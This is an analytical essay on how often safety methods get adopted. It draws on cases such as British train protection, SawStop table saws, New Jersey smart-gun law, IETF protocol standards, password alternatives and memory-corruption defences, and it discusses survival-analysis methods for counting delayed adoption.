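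Automatic train protection (ATP) would prevent collisions after a driver passed a red signal, and accidents caused by speeding or running into the buffers. In Hansard (1995), the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, said that such accidents caused about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railway, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail put the net cost of ATP at about £759 million over 20 years, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1996). The Health and Safety Commission advised that ATP was not "reasonably practicable", the test in British safety law that weighs a risk against the cost of reducing it, and that other safety spending would probably save more lives.

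*The Toss of a Coin*, a memoir on ABCtales by someone who ranked the railway's safety schemes, puts the cost of ATP at around £14 million per life saved. If that figure and the £759 million were calculated on the same basis, the system would have saved about 54 lives in 20 years. The Department of Transport gave the BBC (1999) a figure of £17 million per life. The cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), would cost between £4.6 million and £6.5 million per life. TPWS uses track transmitters at selected signals to trigger the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. It doesn't supervise the train between those places, and a very fast train may not stop in time.

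These figures are averages, and the cost per life differs greatly between lines. Michael Meacher, of the opposition, pointed out in the Commons that fitting ATP to the busiest 30% of the network would cover 80% of passenger miles (Hansard, 1995). If cost is proportional to the length of line and lives saved are proportional to passenger miles, the cost per life on the busy lines would be 0.3/0.8 of £14 million, or about £5.3 million, which is within the range for TPWS. This estimate is rough because trains that also run on other lines would still need the equipment, but it suggests that the choice between fitting the whole network and fitting none of it left out a better option.

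Two collisions followed in which a driver had passed a red signal. Seven people died at Southall in 1997, on a train that carried the pilot version of ATP but had it switched off. At Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington, 31 people died in 1999. The Independent reported from the inquiry that Thames Trains, one of the companies involved, had calculated before the crash that ATP would cost £5.26 million over 20 years and save one life, and had decided against it.

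The crash does not prove this calculation wrong, because a 1 in 31 chance of losing 31 lives also means an average loss of one life. But an average may be a poor guide to rare, catastrophic accidents. *Evaluating train protection systems* (Riddington, Beck and Cowie, 2004), which grew out of work for the official inquiry into both crashes, discusses this difficulty and why the value placed on a life might vary between accidents.

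That inquiry found weaknesses in TPWS but recommended that the railway keep installing it, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that the inquiry also called for full ATP by 2008 on routes where trains exceed 160 km/h. Britain missed that date. Rejecting ATP for the whole network was reasonable on the official figures, because the same money could save about three times as many lives through TPWS. The delay was what harmed safety. The network-wide ATP plan ended in 1995, and the main phase of TPWS was not due for completion until 2003, so for much of that time most lines had neither system.

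### Table saws and personalised handguns

Since 2004, the American company SawStop has sold a table saw that detects the electrical properties of a finger touching the blade and drives a brake into the teeth, usually leaving a small cut instead of an amputation. No company is required to sell saws with this device. Stopping the blade uses up the brake cartridge, and the saws cost more than ordinary ones.

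SawStop's founders petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in 2003 to require such a system on all table saws. The Commission took eight years to begin the formal process. Its 2017 proposal would have limited the cut to 3.5 mm when a probe standing in for a finger touched the blade (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2023). The Commission revised the proposal in 2023 but never finalized it. In a notice of 29 September 2025, it withdrew the proposal and stated that any future attempt would have to start with a new one (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2025).

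Manufacturers had meanwhile agreed on a cheaper measure. According to a report by Consumer Product Safety Commission staff, the industry's voluntary standard has required an improved, removable blade guard since January 2010. The guard protects the user only while it is on the saw. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* quotes a consumer group's figures of 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a total cost of more than $4 billion. Some of those injuries happen on older saws, so the figures do not measure how well the new guards work, but they show that the hazard is still large.

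The Commission's chairman, Peter Feldman, defended the withdrawal of this and several other proposals by criticising rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition", as Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* reports. The Federal Trade Commission also objected to making every manufacturer rely on one company's patented technology. SawStop had tried to answer this objection in a statement published by Industry Today, offering that once a rule took effect, it would give up the patent that opponents called their main obstacle.

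Price and patents are serious objections to a mandate, but they are not evidence that the saw doesn't work. The Commission said in its announcement that the withdrawn proposals "fail to advance safety", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that would have turned many amputations into cuts a few millimetres deep. Dropping the rule was probably a loss for safety, though that doesn't settle whether the benefit would have justified the higher price of every saw. The device remains on sale, so other manufacturers may still adopt it without a rule.

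New Jersey mandated personalised handguns before any were available. These guns are designed to fire only for an authorised user, identified by a fingerprint, for example, or by a radio signal from a watch. They could prevent a child from firing a parent's gun, or a thief from using a stolen one. The state's legislators declared in 2002 that they wanted to encourage manufacturers to develop such guns, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *2017 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2017). To do this, they decided that dealers in the state would have to stop selling most other handguns three years after personalised ones became available in shops.

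New Jersey's law gave opponents of the ban a reason to keep the first personalised handgun out of the shops. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland planned to sell a German model that worked with a watch, but they gave up after furious protests from gun owners, who feared that a sale anywhere in the country would start the three-year countdown to the ban. Giffords' *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, a guide by a gun-control group, notes that the law was in effect from 2003 to 2019 but the state never implemented it.

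In July 2019, New Jersey replaced the threatened ban with a much milder duty. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning personalized handguns* (2019), dealers must stock at least one approved personalized handgun alongside their other guns, but only after a commission has listed a model that meets its standards. The commission settled those standards on 23 June 2023, according to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)*.

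New Jersey's first smart-gun law, passed in 2002, failed, but that doesn't settle whether the guns would have made people safer. Critics worry that the lock might fail when the owner needs to shoot, and supporters expect fewer accidents and thefts. Too few people have owned smart guns for anyone to measure either effect, partly because the 2002 law made dealers afraid to sell them.

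## How should partial, delayed and unfinished adoption be counted?

Most new American cars had automatic seat belts in 1990, and almost none did a few years later. SawStop's blade brake may still spread to other manufacturers. To include such cases in an adoption rate, a researcher has to decide which methods to count, how much use amounts to adoption, and how long to follow each method. Each choice can change the rate severalfold, so she should make all three before she knows the outcomes.

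### Which methods to count

An adoption rate is the number of adopted methods divided by the number of methods in the whole set, the denominator. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 ideas for safety methods, engineers build working prototypes of 200, and trials show that 50 of these are effective. If organisations adopt 20 methods, all from those 50, the adoption rate is 2% for ideas, 10% for prototypes and 40% for methods shown to be effective.

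For a forecast, the denominator should contain methods that have reached the same stage as the one in question. PSOS never ran, so it belongs only among the ideas, while Digital's VAX kernel ran and belongs among the prototypes as well. Someone who quotes the 40% for an untested idea is assuming that it will get through development and trials, which only one in 20 ideas did in this example.

Effectiveness is hard to judge fairly because use produces evidence. NHTSA could compare the risk of death with different kinds of automatic belt because millions of cars had them, but nobody can do the same for personalised handguns, which hardly anyone owns. If the set includes every method ever shown to be effective, adopted methods will qualify more easily than unused ones, and the adoption rate will be too high. A fairer rule would use only evidence from before a method's adoption. It would exclude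 the ignition interlock, which had done no better than a buzzer in NHTSA's earlier study.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as a single method. Formal methods can be counted as one late success or as several separate cases, such as PSOS, KSOS, VIPER, TLA+ and the B method, and industry adopted only the last two of these.

### Three verdicts on Ada

The outcome of a single case can depend just as much on definitions. The table applies three of them to Ada.

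| The method | Intended users | Required level of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ada language | Everyone writing software for the Defense Department | More than half of the code | Not adopted |
| The Ada language | Developers of custom weapons software | More code than any other language | Adopted by the mid-1990s |
| Strict type checking by a compiler | Programmers in general | Standard in several popular languages | Adopted, mostly through other languages |

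The safest standard for counting adoption is the target that the sponsors announced at the start. Even then, the result depends on the threshold. Ada's share of mission-critical code, about a quarter, counts as adoption if the threshold is a fifth but not if it is half. A study of many methods can report its adoption rate at several thresholds to show readers how much the choice matters.

Adoption can also end. Automatic belts count as a success if a method only has to reach the threshold once, but as a failure if it has to stay above it. It is better to record the year use rose above the threshold, the year it fell below, and the reason for the fall, because better protection replaced automatic belts but not the interlock.

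### Ideas that succeed under another name

The table's last row treats the idea behind Ada as the method. Ideas often spread without their original name. Rushby (2007), in *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream*, calls the type checking in a Java or Ada compiler "a simple kind of formal analysis". By that definition, many programmers use formal methods every day without thinking of them that way.

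Rushby also describes checkers that go further. Suppose a program divides by z + 2, where z = 3x + 6y − 1 and x and y are whole numbers. The division would fail if z + 2 were zero, but z + 2 equals 3(x + 2y) + 1, which is always one more than a multiple of three and so never zero. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, can establish this without human help, and the programmer notices only that no warning appears.

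Rushby (2000), in *Disappearing Formal Methods*, had argued for hiding the mathematics in this way. His slides propose making formal methods "disappear inside traditional tools and methods". In 2007 he reported that the first formal methods to find industrial users were automatic analysers that kept those users away from the underlying logic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls such work "automated reasoning", and its *An unexpected discovery* looks back on ten years of it. By 2022, one AWS tool was sending solvers a billion queries a day about who could reach customers' data, and the customers did not have to write any specifications.

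Relabelling techniques can make a field look less successful than it is. A forum question quoted in Computer Things' *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021) lists static analysis (checking a program without running it) and advanced type systems among the formal methods, yet calls the field "relatively niche". It is hard to call the field niche if it includes the analysers that large software companies run on their code. If people stop calling a technique a formal method once it becomes ordinary, the remaining formal methods will always be the ones that haven't caught on. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a similar process in science, obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people no longer cite its source.

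Merton used the term "adumbrationism" for the opposite mistake of reading new ideas back into older work. A generous historian can find a successful descendant for almost any failed method. For example, the type checks in Java do not prove that Ada succeeded, because Pascal had strict type checking in 1970 and Ada's designers started from Pascal.

Crediting failed systems with the later success of their ideas also leads to double counting. Suppose ten failed systems and one successful one are based on the same idea. Counting systems gives one success in 11, or 9%, and counting ideas gives one in one. A historian who credits each failed system with the successful one's adoption gets 11 out of 11, although ten of those systems never found users.

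A defensible rule would credit an old method with a later success only if the new product does the same safety job in essentially the same way and there is evidence that its developers drew on the old method. It would also count each success only once. Under this rule, the early research on capabilities deserves some credit for seL4. Ada would get credit for Java's type checks only if there were evidence that Java's designers took them from Ada rather than from another language.

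### Methods still waiting when the record ends

Even with clear definitions, some outcomes are unknown. A censored case is one in which observation stopped before the outcome was clear. Consider five invented methods, each followed from the year it became usable:

- A: adopted after 5 years
- B: still unused after 10 years, when the record ends
- C: adopted after 15 years
- D: still unused after 20 years, when the record ends
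- E: still unused after 30 years, when the record ends

Treating the three unused methods as failures gives an adoption rate of 40% (two of five). This judges B too early, because it has had less time than C took to be adopted. Leaving out these censored cases gives a rate of 100% (two of two), which is worse because it ignores the longest waits.

The usual solution in medical research is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which lets each case contribute for as long as it is under observation. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, it multiplies together the chances of getting through successive intervals. Let n₁ be the number of methods unused and under observation just before the first adoption, and d₁ the number adopted at that time, with n₂ and d₂ for the next adoption, and so on. The estimated share still waiting is

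(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Five methods are waiting just before year 5, when organisations adopt A, so the first factor is 4/5. Only three are waiting and under observation just before year 15, because organisations have adopted A and the record of B has ended. Organisations then adopt C, so the second factor is 2/3. The estimated share still waiting is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%, so the estimated share adopted within 15 years is 47%. The calculation subtracts censored cases as well as completed ones from the number still waiting, an easily missed step that *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains. The estimate stays at 47% up to year 30, but from year 20 it depends on E alone.

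The calculation assumes that methods that drop out of the record are as likely to be adopted later as methods that stay in it. That assumption is reasonable if the record of B ends only because B is recent. But if historians lost track of B because its developers had given up, the estimate is too high.

Superseded methods need different treatment because their outcome is known. Once the Defense Department had chosen another design for Autodin II, for example, there was no reason to keep waiting for the network to adopt the verified kernel. Suppose another method had similarly replaced B in year 10. By year 15, organisations would have adopted 40% of the five methods, 20% would have been superseded, and 40% could still be adopted. Treating B as censored would wrongly raise the estimated adoption rate to 47%.

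Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show the same error in data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants. The cancer returned in 154 of them, and 343 died without a relapse. An analysis that treats those deaths as censored overestimates the risk of relapse. It also makes patients over 30 look slightly more likely to be cured, when more of them had died of something else first.

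### The chance for a method already passed over

A researcher with an unused method wants to know how likely organisations are to adopt it, given that they have not done so yet. Suppose they will eventually adopt a share π of all methods and never adopt the rest. Let S(t) be the chance that a method from the eventually adopted group is still waiting after t years. At that point, methods that organisations will adopt later make up πS(t) of the original set, and methods that they will never adopt make up 1 − π. The chance that an unused method belongs to the eventually adopted group is therefore

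πS(t) / (πS(t) + 1 − π)

A mixture cure model allows for cases that will never have the event being studied, and estimates separately whether the event will happen and when. The name comes from medicine, where patients who never have the event, such as a relapse, are considered cured. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies the method to autism, which some children will never have, however long researchers wait. Marketing researchers fitted a similar model to data on 3,689 banks, estimating separately whether a bank would ever install cash machines and when.

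For example, suppose π is 0.4 and the waits follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 years, so S(t) = e^(−t/20). A method in the eventually adopted group then has the same chance of adoption in every year that it is still waiting. Both inputs are made up for illustration. The table shows the results for 1,000 methods under these assumptions.

| Years since the method became usable | Adopted so far | Unused, adopted later | Never adopted | Chance of eventual adoption if still unused |
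|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| 10 | 157 | 243 | 600 | 29% |
| 20 | 253 | 147 | 600 | 20% |
| 30 | 311 | 89 | 600 | 13% |
| 50 | 367 | 33 | 600 | 5% |

In this model, the chance that a still-unused method will eventually be adopted falls over time because organisations keep adopting methods from the group that will eventually be used, while the group that never will be stays at 600. The delay itself does not make any method worse.

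The same arithmetic applies to cancer patients, for whom the event is death from the disease. A long wait without the event is evidence that it will never happen. *Quantifying statistical cure in unresectable locally advanced esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* estimates that treatment cured only 10.8% of the patients in a large comparison group, but about 40% of those still alive after five years and more than 80% of those still alive after nine.

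An overall adoption rate such as π is therefore the wrong rate for a method that organisations have so far left unused, because it includes methods they adopted early. Suppose a study follows 100 methods until every outcome is known, and organisations adopt 30 within five years and another 10 later. The overall rate is 40%. But organisations adopt only 10 of the 70 methods still unused after five years, so the rate for a method unused that long is 14%.

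How quickly the chance of eventual adoption falls with disuse depends on how long methods usually wait to be adopted. If organisations hardly ever adopt a kind of method in its first 15 years, perhaps because it needs new tools and trained staff, S(10) is close to 1 and ten years of disuse is almost no evidence against later adoption. This is a fair defence of a young method, provided there is evidence that similar methods started as slowly.

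The length of a delay also depends on the starting date. Counting the years before Ada had usable compilers as years of rejection would be misleading. Similarly, MONA's current disuse is weak evidence about whether developers will adopt it later, because its inventors do not yet recommend using it.

### Telling "never" from "not yet"

Nobody knows π or S(t) in advance, and a short study cannot estimate them separately. Suppose organisations in one field eventually adopt 40% of methods, after an average wait of 20 years, and organisations in another eventually adopt every method, after an average wait of 58 years. If the waits are exponential in both fields, the share of methods adopted is almost the same in each for the first decade.

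| Years | Adopted, if 40% ever are | Adopted, if all eventually are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 16% | 16% |
| 50 | 37% | 58% |
| No limit | 40% | 100% |

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states that observation has to last beyond the longest wait among cases that will eventually have the event to tell them apart from cases that never will. Otherwise, a case still open at the end could belong to either group, and the two are "observationally indistinguishable".

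A practical test by Selukar and Othus divides S(t) at the end of the study by the share of all cases still waiting. Follow-up is long enough if the result is below 0.05. In the example with 40% and 20 years, the result is still 0.32 after 30 years and takes about 70 years to fall below 0.05, but SRI began designing PSOS only a little over 50 years ago.

Researchers often look for a plateau, a long stretch with no further events, and assume that any cases still without the event by then will never have it. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging the plateau by eye can lead them to overestimate the share of cases that will never have the event.

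Formal tests of whether follow-up was long enough can also fail. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases that would all eventually have the event, with a risk that rose and fell in waves. When observation ended around the first low point in risk, 55 to 60% of the cases seemed never to have the event, yet the standard tests indicated that follow-up had been long enough. Extending observation to the next low point reduced this share to about 25%, and the tests again indicated that follow-up was long enough.

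The simulation is artificial, as Putter and Andersen acknowledge, but safety methods could follow a similar pattern. If Friedman was right that people in a crisis use the ideas already available, adoptions will come in bursts, and researchers who end a study between two crises will mistake the quiet period for permanent rejection.

Short follow-up can make an estimate too high or too low. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable.

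Some statisticians have tried to relax the condition. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) treats follow-up as practically sufficient if an event after the end of the study is very unlikely. The test assumes that late events do not become more frequent over time, and a crisis that brought old methods back into use would violate that assumption. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) estimates how long a study needs to run by fitting a curve to the waiting times. For safety methods, researchers would have to choose that curve without having seen the longest waits.

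Putter and Andersen recommend estimating how many cases have had the event by each date, and how many have had a competing event, rather than what eventually happens to all cases. For safety methods, this means reporting the shares adopted, superseded and still unused within, say, 20 years of becoming usable. These shares don't settle what will happen to the methods still unused, but a funder can compare them with figures from other fields if the studies use the same denominator and adoption threshold.

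## How often are proposals in computing adopted when all are counted?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has the best records of proposals in computing, including the unsuccessful ones. It is an open organisation of engineers, companies and researchers that writes protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. It publishes them in a numbered series of documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Nobody has to follow an RFC, and companies that make browsers or routers choose which ones to build into their products, so some are used on billions of devices and others on none. All RFCs stay in the archive, so researchers can draw a sample without regard to whether the documents were adopted.

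### Six in ten published standards

Guérin (2018), in *Network Technology Adoption*, reports that about 60% of a random sample of 200 RFCs succeeded, meaning that their target audience widely adopted them. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 53% to 67%. Guérin took up the subject because most of the systems he helped develop during about 12 years of networking work at IBM never spread widely.

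Guérin and his co-authors then labelled a larger set of RFCs, which *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues, 2017) analyses. They started from about 2,500 RFCs that had become Internet Standards or Proposed Standards, and sampled each technical area in proportion to its size. The first version of the dataset had about 450 documents, of which 251 remained after cleaning. These date from 1983 to 2011, so the newest had at most six years to be adopted before the results were published, and the oldest had more than thirty.

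The share of successes in this set follows from a score in a later analysis, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues' *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021). McQuistin and colleagues reused the labels, which count an RFC as deployed if companies implemented it and it saw widespread, largely commercial use. They wanted to predict deployment, and for comparison they scored a trivial rule that predicts success every time. Their measure, F1, combines the share of predicted successes that are real (precision) with the share of real successes that the rule finds (recall). A rule that always predicts success finds all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share of successes, p. Then

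F1 = 2p / (1 + p), so p = F1 / (2 − F1)

The rule scored 0.757, which gives p = 0.61, or 153 of the 251 documents. The researchers used a case-control design, which samples successes and failures separately, so the share of successes can reflect the sampling rather than the actual rate of success. That is less of a worry here because the result agrees with the random sample of 200.

Levä and Suomi are much more pessimistic in *Framework for analyzing feasibility of Internet protocols*, writing that most protocols the IETF develops fail to achieve their goals because too few people adopt them. Both statements could be true, because a successful protocol attracts extensions and revisions, each with its own RFC, while a failed one may have only one RFC. Counting RFCs therefore gives successful protocols more weight than counting protocols would.

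### What happens before publication

RFCs are already a selected group of proposals. Anyone can submit a draft, but before it becomes an RFC, a working group usually has to adopt it, agree on it and get it through several reviews. In 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues, contributors submitted 7,547 drafts and the IETF produced 309 RFCs. One proposal can go through many drafts, so the ratio of 4% is not the success rate of proposals. But if, for example, one proposal in three were published and companies hardly ever used the others, a 60% success rate among published standards would be a rate of about 20% among all proposals.

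Christian Huitema's *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (2021) acknowledges that studying only published RFCs introduces "survivor bias". Huitema suggests drawing perhaps 20 abandoned drafts at random and finding out why each one stopped. Their authors might have discovered a flaw, a better solution might have appeared, or a dispute between factions might have blocked a good idea. He did not do this himself but hoped someone else would.

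Some RFCs also describe technology that people already use. One document in Huitema's sample covers CUBIC, a method for deciding how fast a computer should send data without overloading the network. CUBIC was defined in 2005, and Linux and other major operating systems had adopted it long before the RFC appeared in 2018. It counts as a highly deployed standard, but its deployment is not evidence that an unused method will be adopted. The 60% rate includes both such cases and proposals that had no users when the IETF published them.

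### Which standards companies used

McQuistin and colleagues had enough data on 155 of the documents to compare many more features. Their regression results allow a rough calculation of success rates for different kinds of document. For a yes-or-no feature, the coefficient appears to be the natural logarithm of the ratio of deployed to undeployed documents with that feature. For example, the coefficient for having an author in Asia is −0.8755, the natural logarithm of 5/12, which fits the sample's 17 such documents if 5 were deployed and 12 were not. The table converts other coefficients in the same way.

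| Kind of document | Share deployed |
|---|---|
| Replaces an earlier RFC | 82% |
| Adds value to other protocols | 69% |
| New, with no established rival | 65% |
| Requires changes only at the two ends of a connection | 64% |
| Improves security | 59% |
| All 155 documents | 57% |
| Comes from the IETF's security area | 56% |
| New, with an established rival | 45% |
| May require changes across the whole internet | 25% |

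Several of these groups contain only about 20 documents, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between the first and last rows is large, though, and easy to explain. A new version of a protocol that everyone uses already has users, whereas a protocol that requires changes across the whole internet may not benefit the first company to adopt it.

Security documents did about as well as the average, which is encouraging for safety methods, but other analyses suggest large differences between types of protocol. In a preliminary study, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that among new application and transport protocols, extensions aimed at security were the most likely to fail. Guérin's later results show that improving security made success more likely for protocols used to route traffic and manage networks. One possible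 reason for the difference is that network operators benefit directly from securing their own equipment, while a security extension to an application often does nothing until the other side installs it too.

Given one deployed and one undeployed document, the best model by McQuistin and colleagues ranked the deployed one higher about 84% of the time. It is less useful for forecasting, because one of its strongest predictors is how often other RFCs cite a document in the year after publication, which isn't known until that year is over. The researchers also had 177 candidate features for only 155 documents, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. But their main findings agree with earlier advice from the IETF's architecture board, Thaler and Aboba's *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (2008), which drew on case studies. As McQuistin and colleagues summarise it, a successful protocol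 meets a need, can spread step by step and is open to extension.

IPv6 had nearly every disadvantage identified in these studies. The IETF published it in December 1995 to replace the internet's addressing system, IPv4, which was going to run out of addresses. IPv6 could not communicate directly with IPv4, required changes to other protocols and offered little besides more addresses. In Guérin's model, it had a 1.5% chance of success. Removing three of its disadvantages (the changes to other protocols, the incompatibility and the need for everyone to adopt it) would have raised that estimate to 75%.

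Companies mostly ignored IPv6 until 2009. Then IPv4 addresses became scarce and costly, governments issued mandates, and equipment makers fixed the faults that had made IPv6 slower. By 2018, about 28% of the thousand most popular websites supported it, twice the share in 2014. IPv6 is not a safety method, but it is an example of a technology that spread well over a decade after it became available. It spread because IPv4 addresses were running out, and safety methods rarely replace something that is running out.

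### Twenty documents from 2018

Huitema studied a smaller set in more detail, choosing 20 of the roughly 209 RFCs published in 2018 at random and asking their authors whether anyone had implemented or used them. His deployment ratings are undated, but he collected his other data in October 2019 and April 2020, so most of the documents had been out for around two years.

| Deployment | Documents |
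|---|---|
| High | 3 |
| Medium | 6 |
| Some | 3 |
| One implementation | 3 |
| Unknown | 4 |
| Not applicable (an opinion piece) | 1 |

If only high deployment counts as success, the rate is 3 of 19, or 16%. Counting medium deployment as well raises it to 47%, and leaving out the four unknown cases raises it further, to 60%. Huitema warns that 20 documents are too few to estimate ratios, and he gives no exact thresholds for his ratings. One "medium" document had no implementation of its own but described uses for a routing technology that companies were deploying.

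Adoption of the security documents in the sample ranged from wide use to almost none. Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had 21 listed implementations and already protected a large fraction of encrypted connections. It replaced a version that every browser used. The relevant working group failed to agree on a proposal for secure password logins within TLS, which took six and a half years to be published and had one implementation. Another RFC deprecated two weak encryption methods in Kerberos, a widely used login system, and Huitema reports that engineers were phasing them out "very slowly".

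A rating can soon become outdated, as happened with Token Binding, which ties a user's login to her device so that a thief can't use a copied login cookie elsewhere. Huitema rated its two RFCs as medium, though he noted that some implementers had lost interest in one of them. Google had already dropped support from Chrome, the most popular browser, around the time the RFCs came out, so websites had little reason to support Token Binding.

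### A catalogue of failures

Unlike a list of successful precedents, RFC 9049, which Spencer Dawkins edited for an IETF-affiliated research group in 2021, covers nine techniques that mostly failed or only partly succeeded. The group wanted to learn from earlier attempts to let computers at the ends of a connection discover or influence what happens along the path between them. One technique, Quick-Start, would have let a computer begin sending at high speed if every router on the path approved the request, so a single router that did not understand the request could prevent it. This fits the data of McQuistin and colleagues, in which companies deployed only a quarter of the documents that might require changes across the whole internet.

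*How not to IETF* (Welzl, Ott and colleagues, 2023) likewise draws lessons from failed attempts at standardisation. Such collections are biased in the opposite direction from precedent lists, because their compilers look for failures. Combining the two kinds of list does not give a success rate. Five late successes and nine failures do not mean that 5 in 14 proposals succeed, because each count depends on how long its compiler searched.

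One technique in the catalogue has since become more widely used. Explicit Congestion Notification lets an overloaded router mark data packets instead of discarding them, which signals the sender to slow down. The IETF standardised it in 2001, but for years few networks used it. In 2025 the American internet provider Comcast began rolling out a service that relies on it to reduce delays in video calls and games. Some of the catalogue's other failures may also be censored cases, meaning that they could still be adopted.

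### Thirty-five replacements for the password

Security researchers have been trying to replace passwords for decades. *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), by Joseph Bonneau and colleagues, assessed 35 alternatives from about twenty years of work, including fingerprint readers, picture-based logins, code-generating devices and password managers. The 35 were chosen to represent the main approaches, not drawn at random. Each was rated on 25 possible benefits, 8 concerning ease of use, 6 ease of deployment and 11 security.

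No alternative offered every benefit of ordinary passwords. Many were more secure, but most of those cost more, were harder to use or required websites to change their software. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that academic proposals had often failed because their inventors considered too few of the constraints that websites and users face.

If adoption means replacing passwords on most websites, none of the 35 schemes has succeeded so far. If everyday use alongside passwords is enough, at least eight (23%) have, among them browser password managers, login through Facebook, codes sent by text message and fingerprint readers. Most of the eight were already in wide use in 2012, so they are not late adoptions. Most schemes that existed mainly in research papers in 2012, such as Pico, a dedicated login device, have not come into everyday use.

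The strongest challenger to passwords today, the passkey, was not on the list. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that the user's device creates for one website. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays with the user. To log her in, the website sends a random number. She unlocks her device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the number with the private key. The website then checks the signature with the public key. A thief who steals the website's database gets nothing he can log in with. A fake website can't trick the user into giving away her key, because the browser will use it only on the real site.

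The World Wide Web Consortium standardised the technology underlying passkeys in 2019, and in 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly committed to supporting passkeys across devices. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, published figures from several large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Passkeys were available for 93% of accounts, users had set one up on 36%, and 26% of logins used one. These companies promote passkeys and adopted them early, so the shares across the whole web are probably much lower. Even so, a quarter of logins at companies this large meets many reasonable thresholds for adoption.

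Passkeys can also be traced partly to the YubiKey, one of the 35 schemes that Bonneau and colleagues rated. The YubiKey is a small device that originally typed a one-time code into the login page. Its maker, Yubico, then worked with Google on a key-based standard that became part of the foundation for passkeys. If the success of passkeys is credited to the YubiKey, one of the 35 was adopted late. But the method had changed substantially by then, and it needed browsers, phones and websites to support it together.

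### Defences against memory corruption

A program in C or C++ may overwrite neighbouring memory when it receives more data than it has reserved space for. That memory may contain the address of the instruction to run next, and an attacker who chooses that address takes control of the program. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), László Szekeres and colleagues surveyed three decades of defences against such attacks, aiming to cover the main approaches. They classified the defences by the stage of an attack that each one tries to stop.

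Three defences were in wide use. One stops the processor from running anything stored as data. Another moves a program's parts to random places in memory, so that an attacker can't predict the right address. The third puts a secret value in front of a return address and checks it before the program uses that address. Attackers had found ways round all three. Researchers had proposed stronger defences, including tools that check every access to memory, but the most thorough of them roughly doubled a program's running time. Szekeres and colleagues observed that defences which slow programs down by more than about 10% are rarely widely adopted.

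Manufacturers have since adopted several of the stronger ideas:

- Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, restricts the places a program can jump to. Microsoft added a simplified version to Windows about ten years later, and Google has used another on Android phones since 2018.
- A shadow stack keeps a second, protected copy of return addresses. Researchers were building software versions by about 2001, and Intel put the idea into its processors in 2020.
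- Memory tagging gives each piece of memory a small label that a program must match to use it. Arm added it to its processor designs in 2018, and in September 2025 Apple announced phones that keep it switched on for the most sensitive software.

These safety methods really were adopted late, the first two after about ten to twenty years. In all three cases, engineers made the method efficient enough to use, often by moving the work into the processor or accepting weaker protection. Software that checks every memory access in existing C programs is still used mainly for testing. Szekeres and colleagues chose the approaches before these outcomes were known, so the comparison is fairer than a list of precedents. It still can't be used to estimate an adoption rate for individual proposals, because each approach covers many published variants and nobody has followed them all.

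### Lampson's yes, no and maybe

In *Computer Systems Research*, slides from a 1999 talk, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist who had helped design some of the first personal computers, sorted 23 ideas by whether they had worked. He marked nine as yes, including virtual memory and the web, five as maybe, and nine as no, which he labelled "Not Yet?". He chose the ideas by his own sense of what mattered, so the list leaves out any too obscure for him to consider, and he judged them by an informal standard. But he did so before anyone knew what would happen to them next, which makes the nine marked no a small cohort of methods already passed over.

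Lampson returned to the list seven years later in *Gold and Fool's Gold* (2006). The nine ideas he had marked no were all still a no, and none of the 14 he had marked no or maybe had become a yes. He had evidently reconsidered the list, because he moved RISC, a style of processor with simple instructions, from maybe to no. That verdict looks strange today, since nearly all smartphones use RISC processors, and it shows that an expert's no can be wrong.

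In 2015 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the 1999 list and judged distributed computing, which spreads a task over many machines, a clear success. The next table extends the comparison to the present. An idea meets the strict standard if it has become routine in the field it was meant for, and the generous standard if a substantial part of it has.

| Lampson's "no" in 1999 and 2006 | Use since then | Strict | Generous |
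|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed computing | The basis of cloud services | Yes | Yes |
| Remote procedure calls (running a routine on another machine) | Routine in large data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Functional programming | Many of its features are in popular languages | No | Yes |
| "Fancy type systems" | Rust and TypeScript use some of the ideas | No | Yes |
| Formal methods | Chips, cryptography and some cloud services | No | Yes |
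| Capabilities | Specialised systems and experimental processors | No | No |
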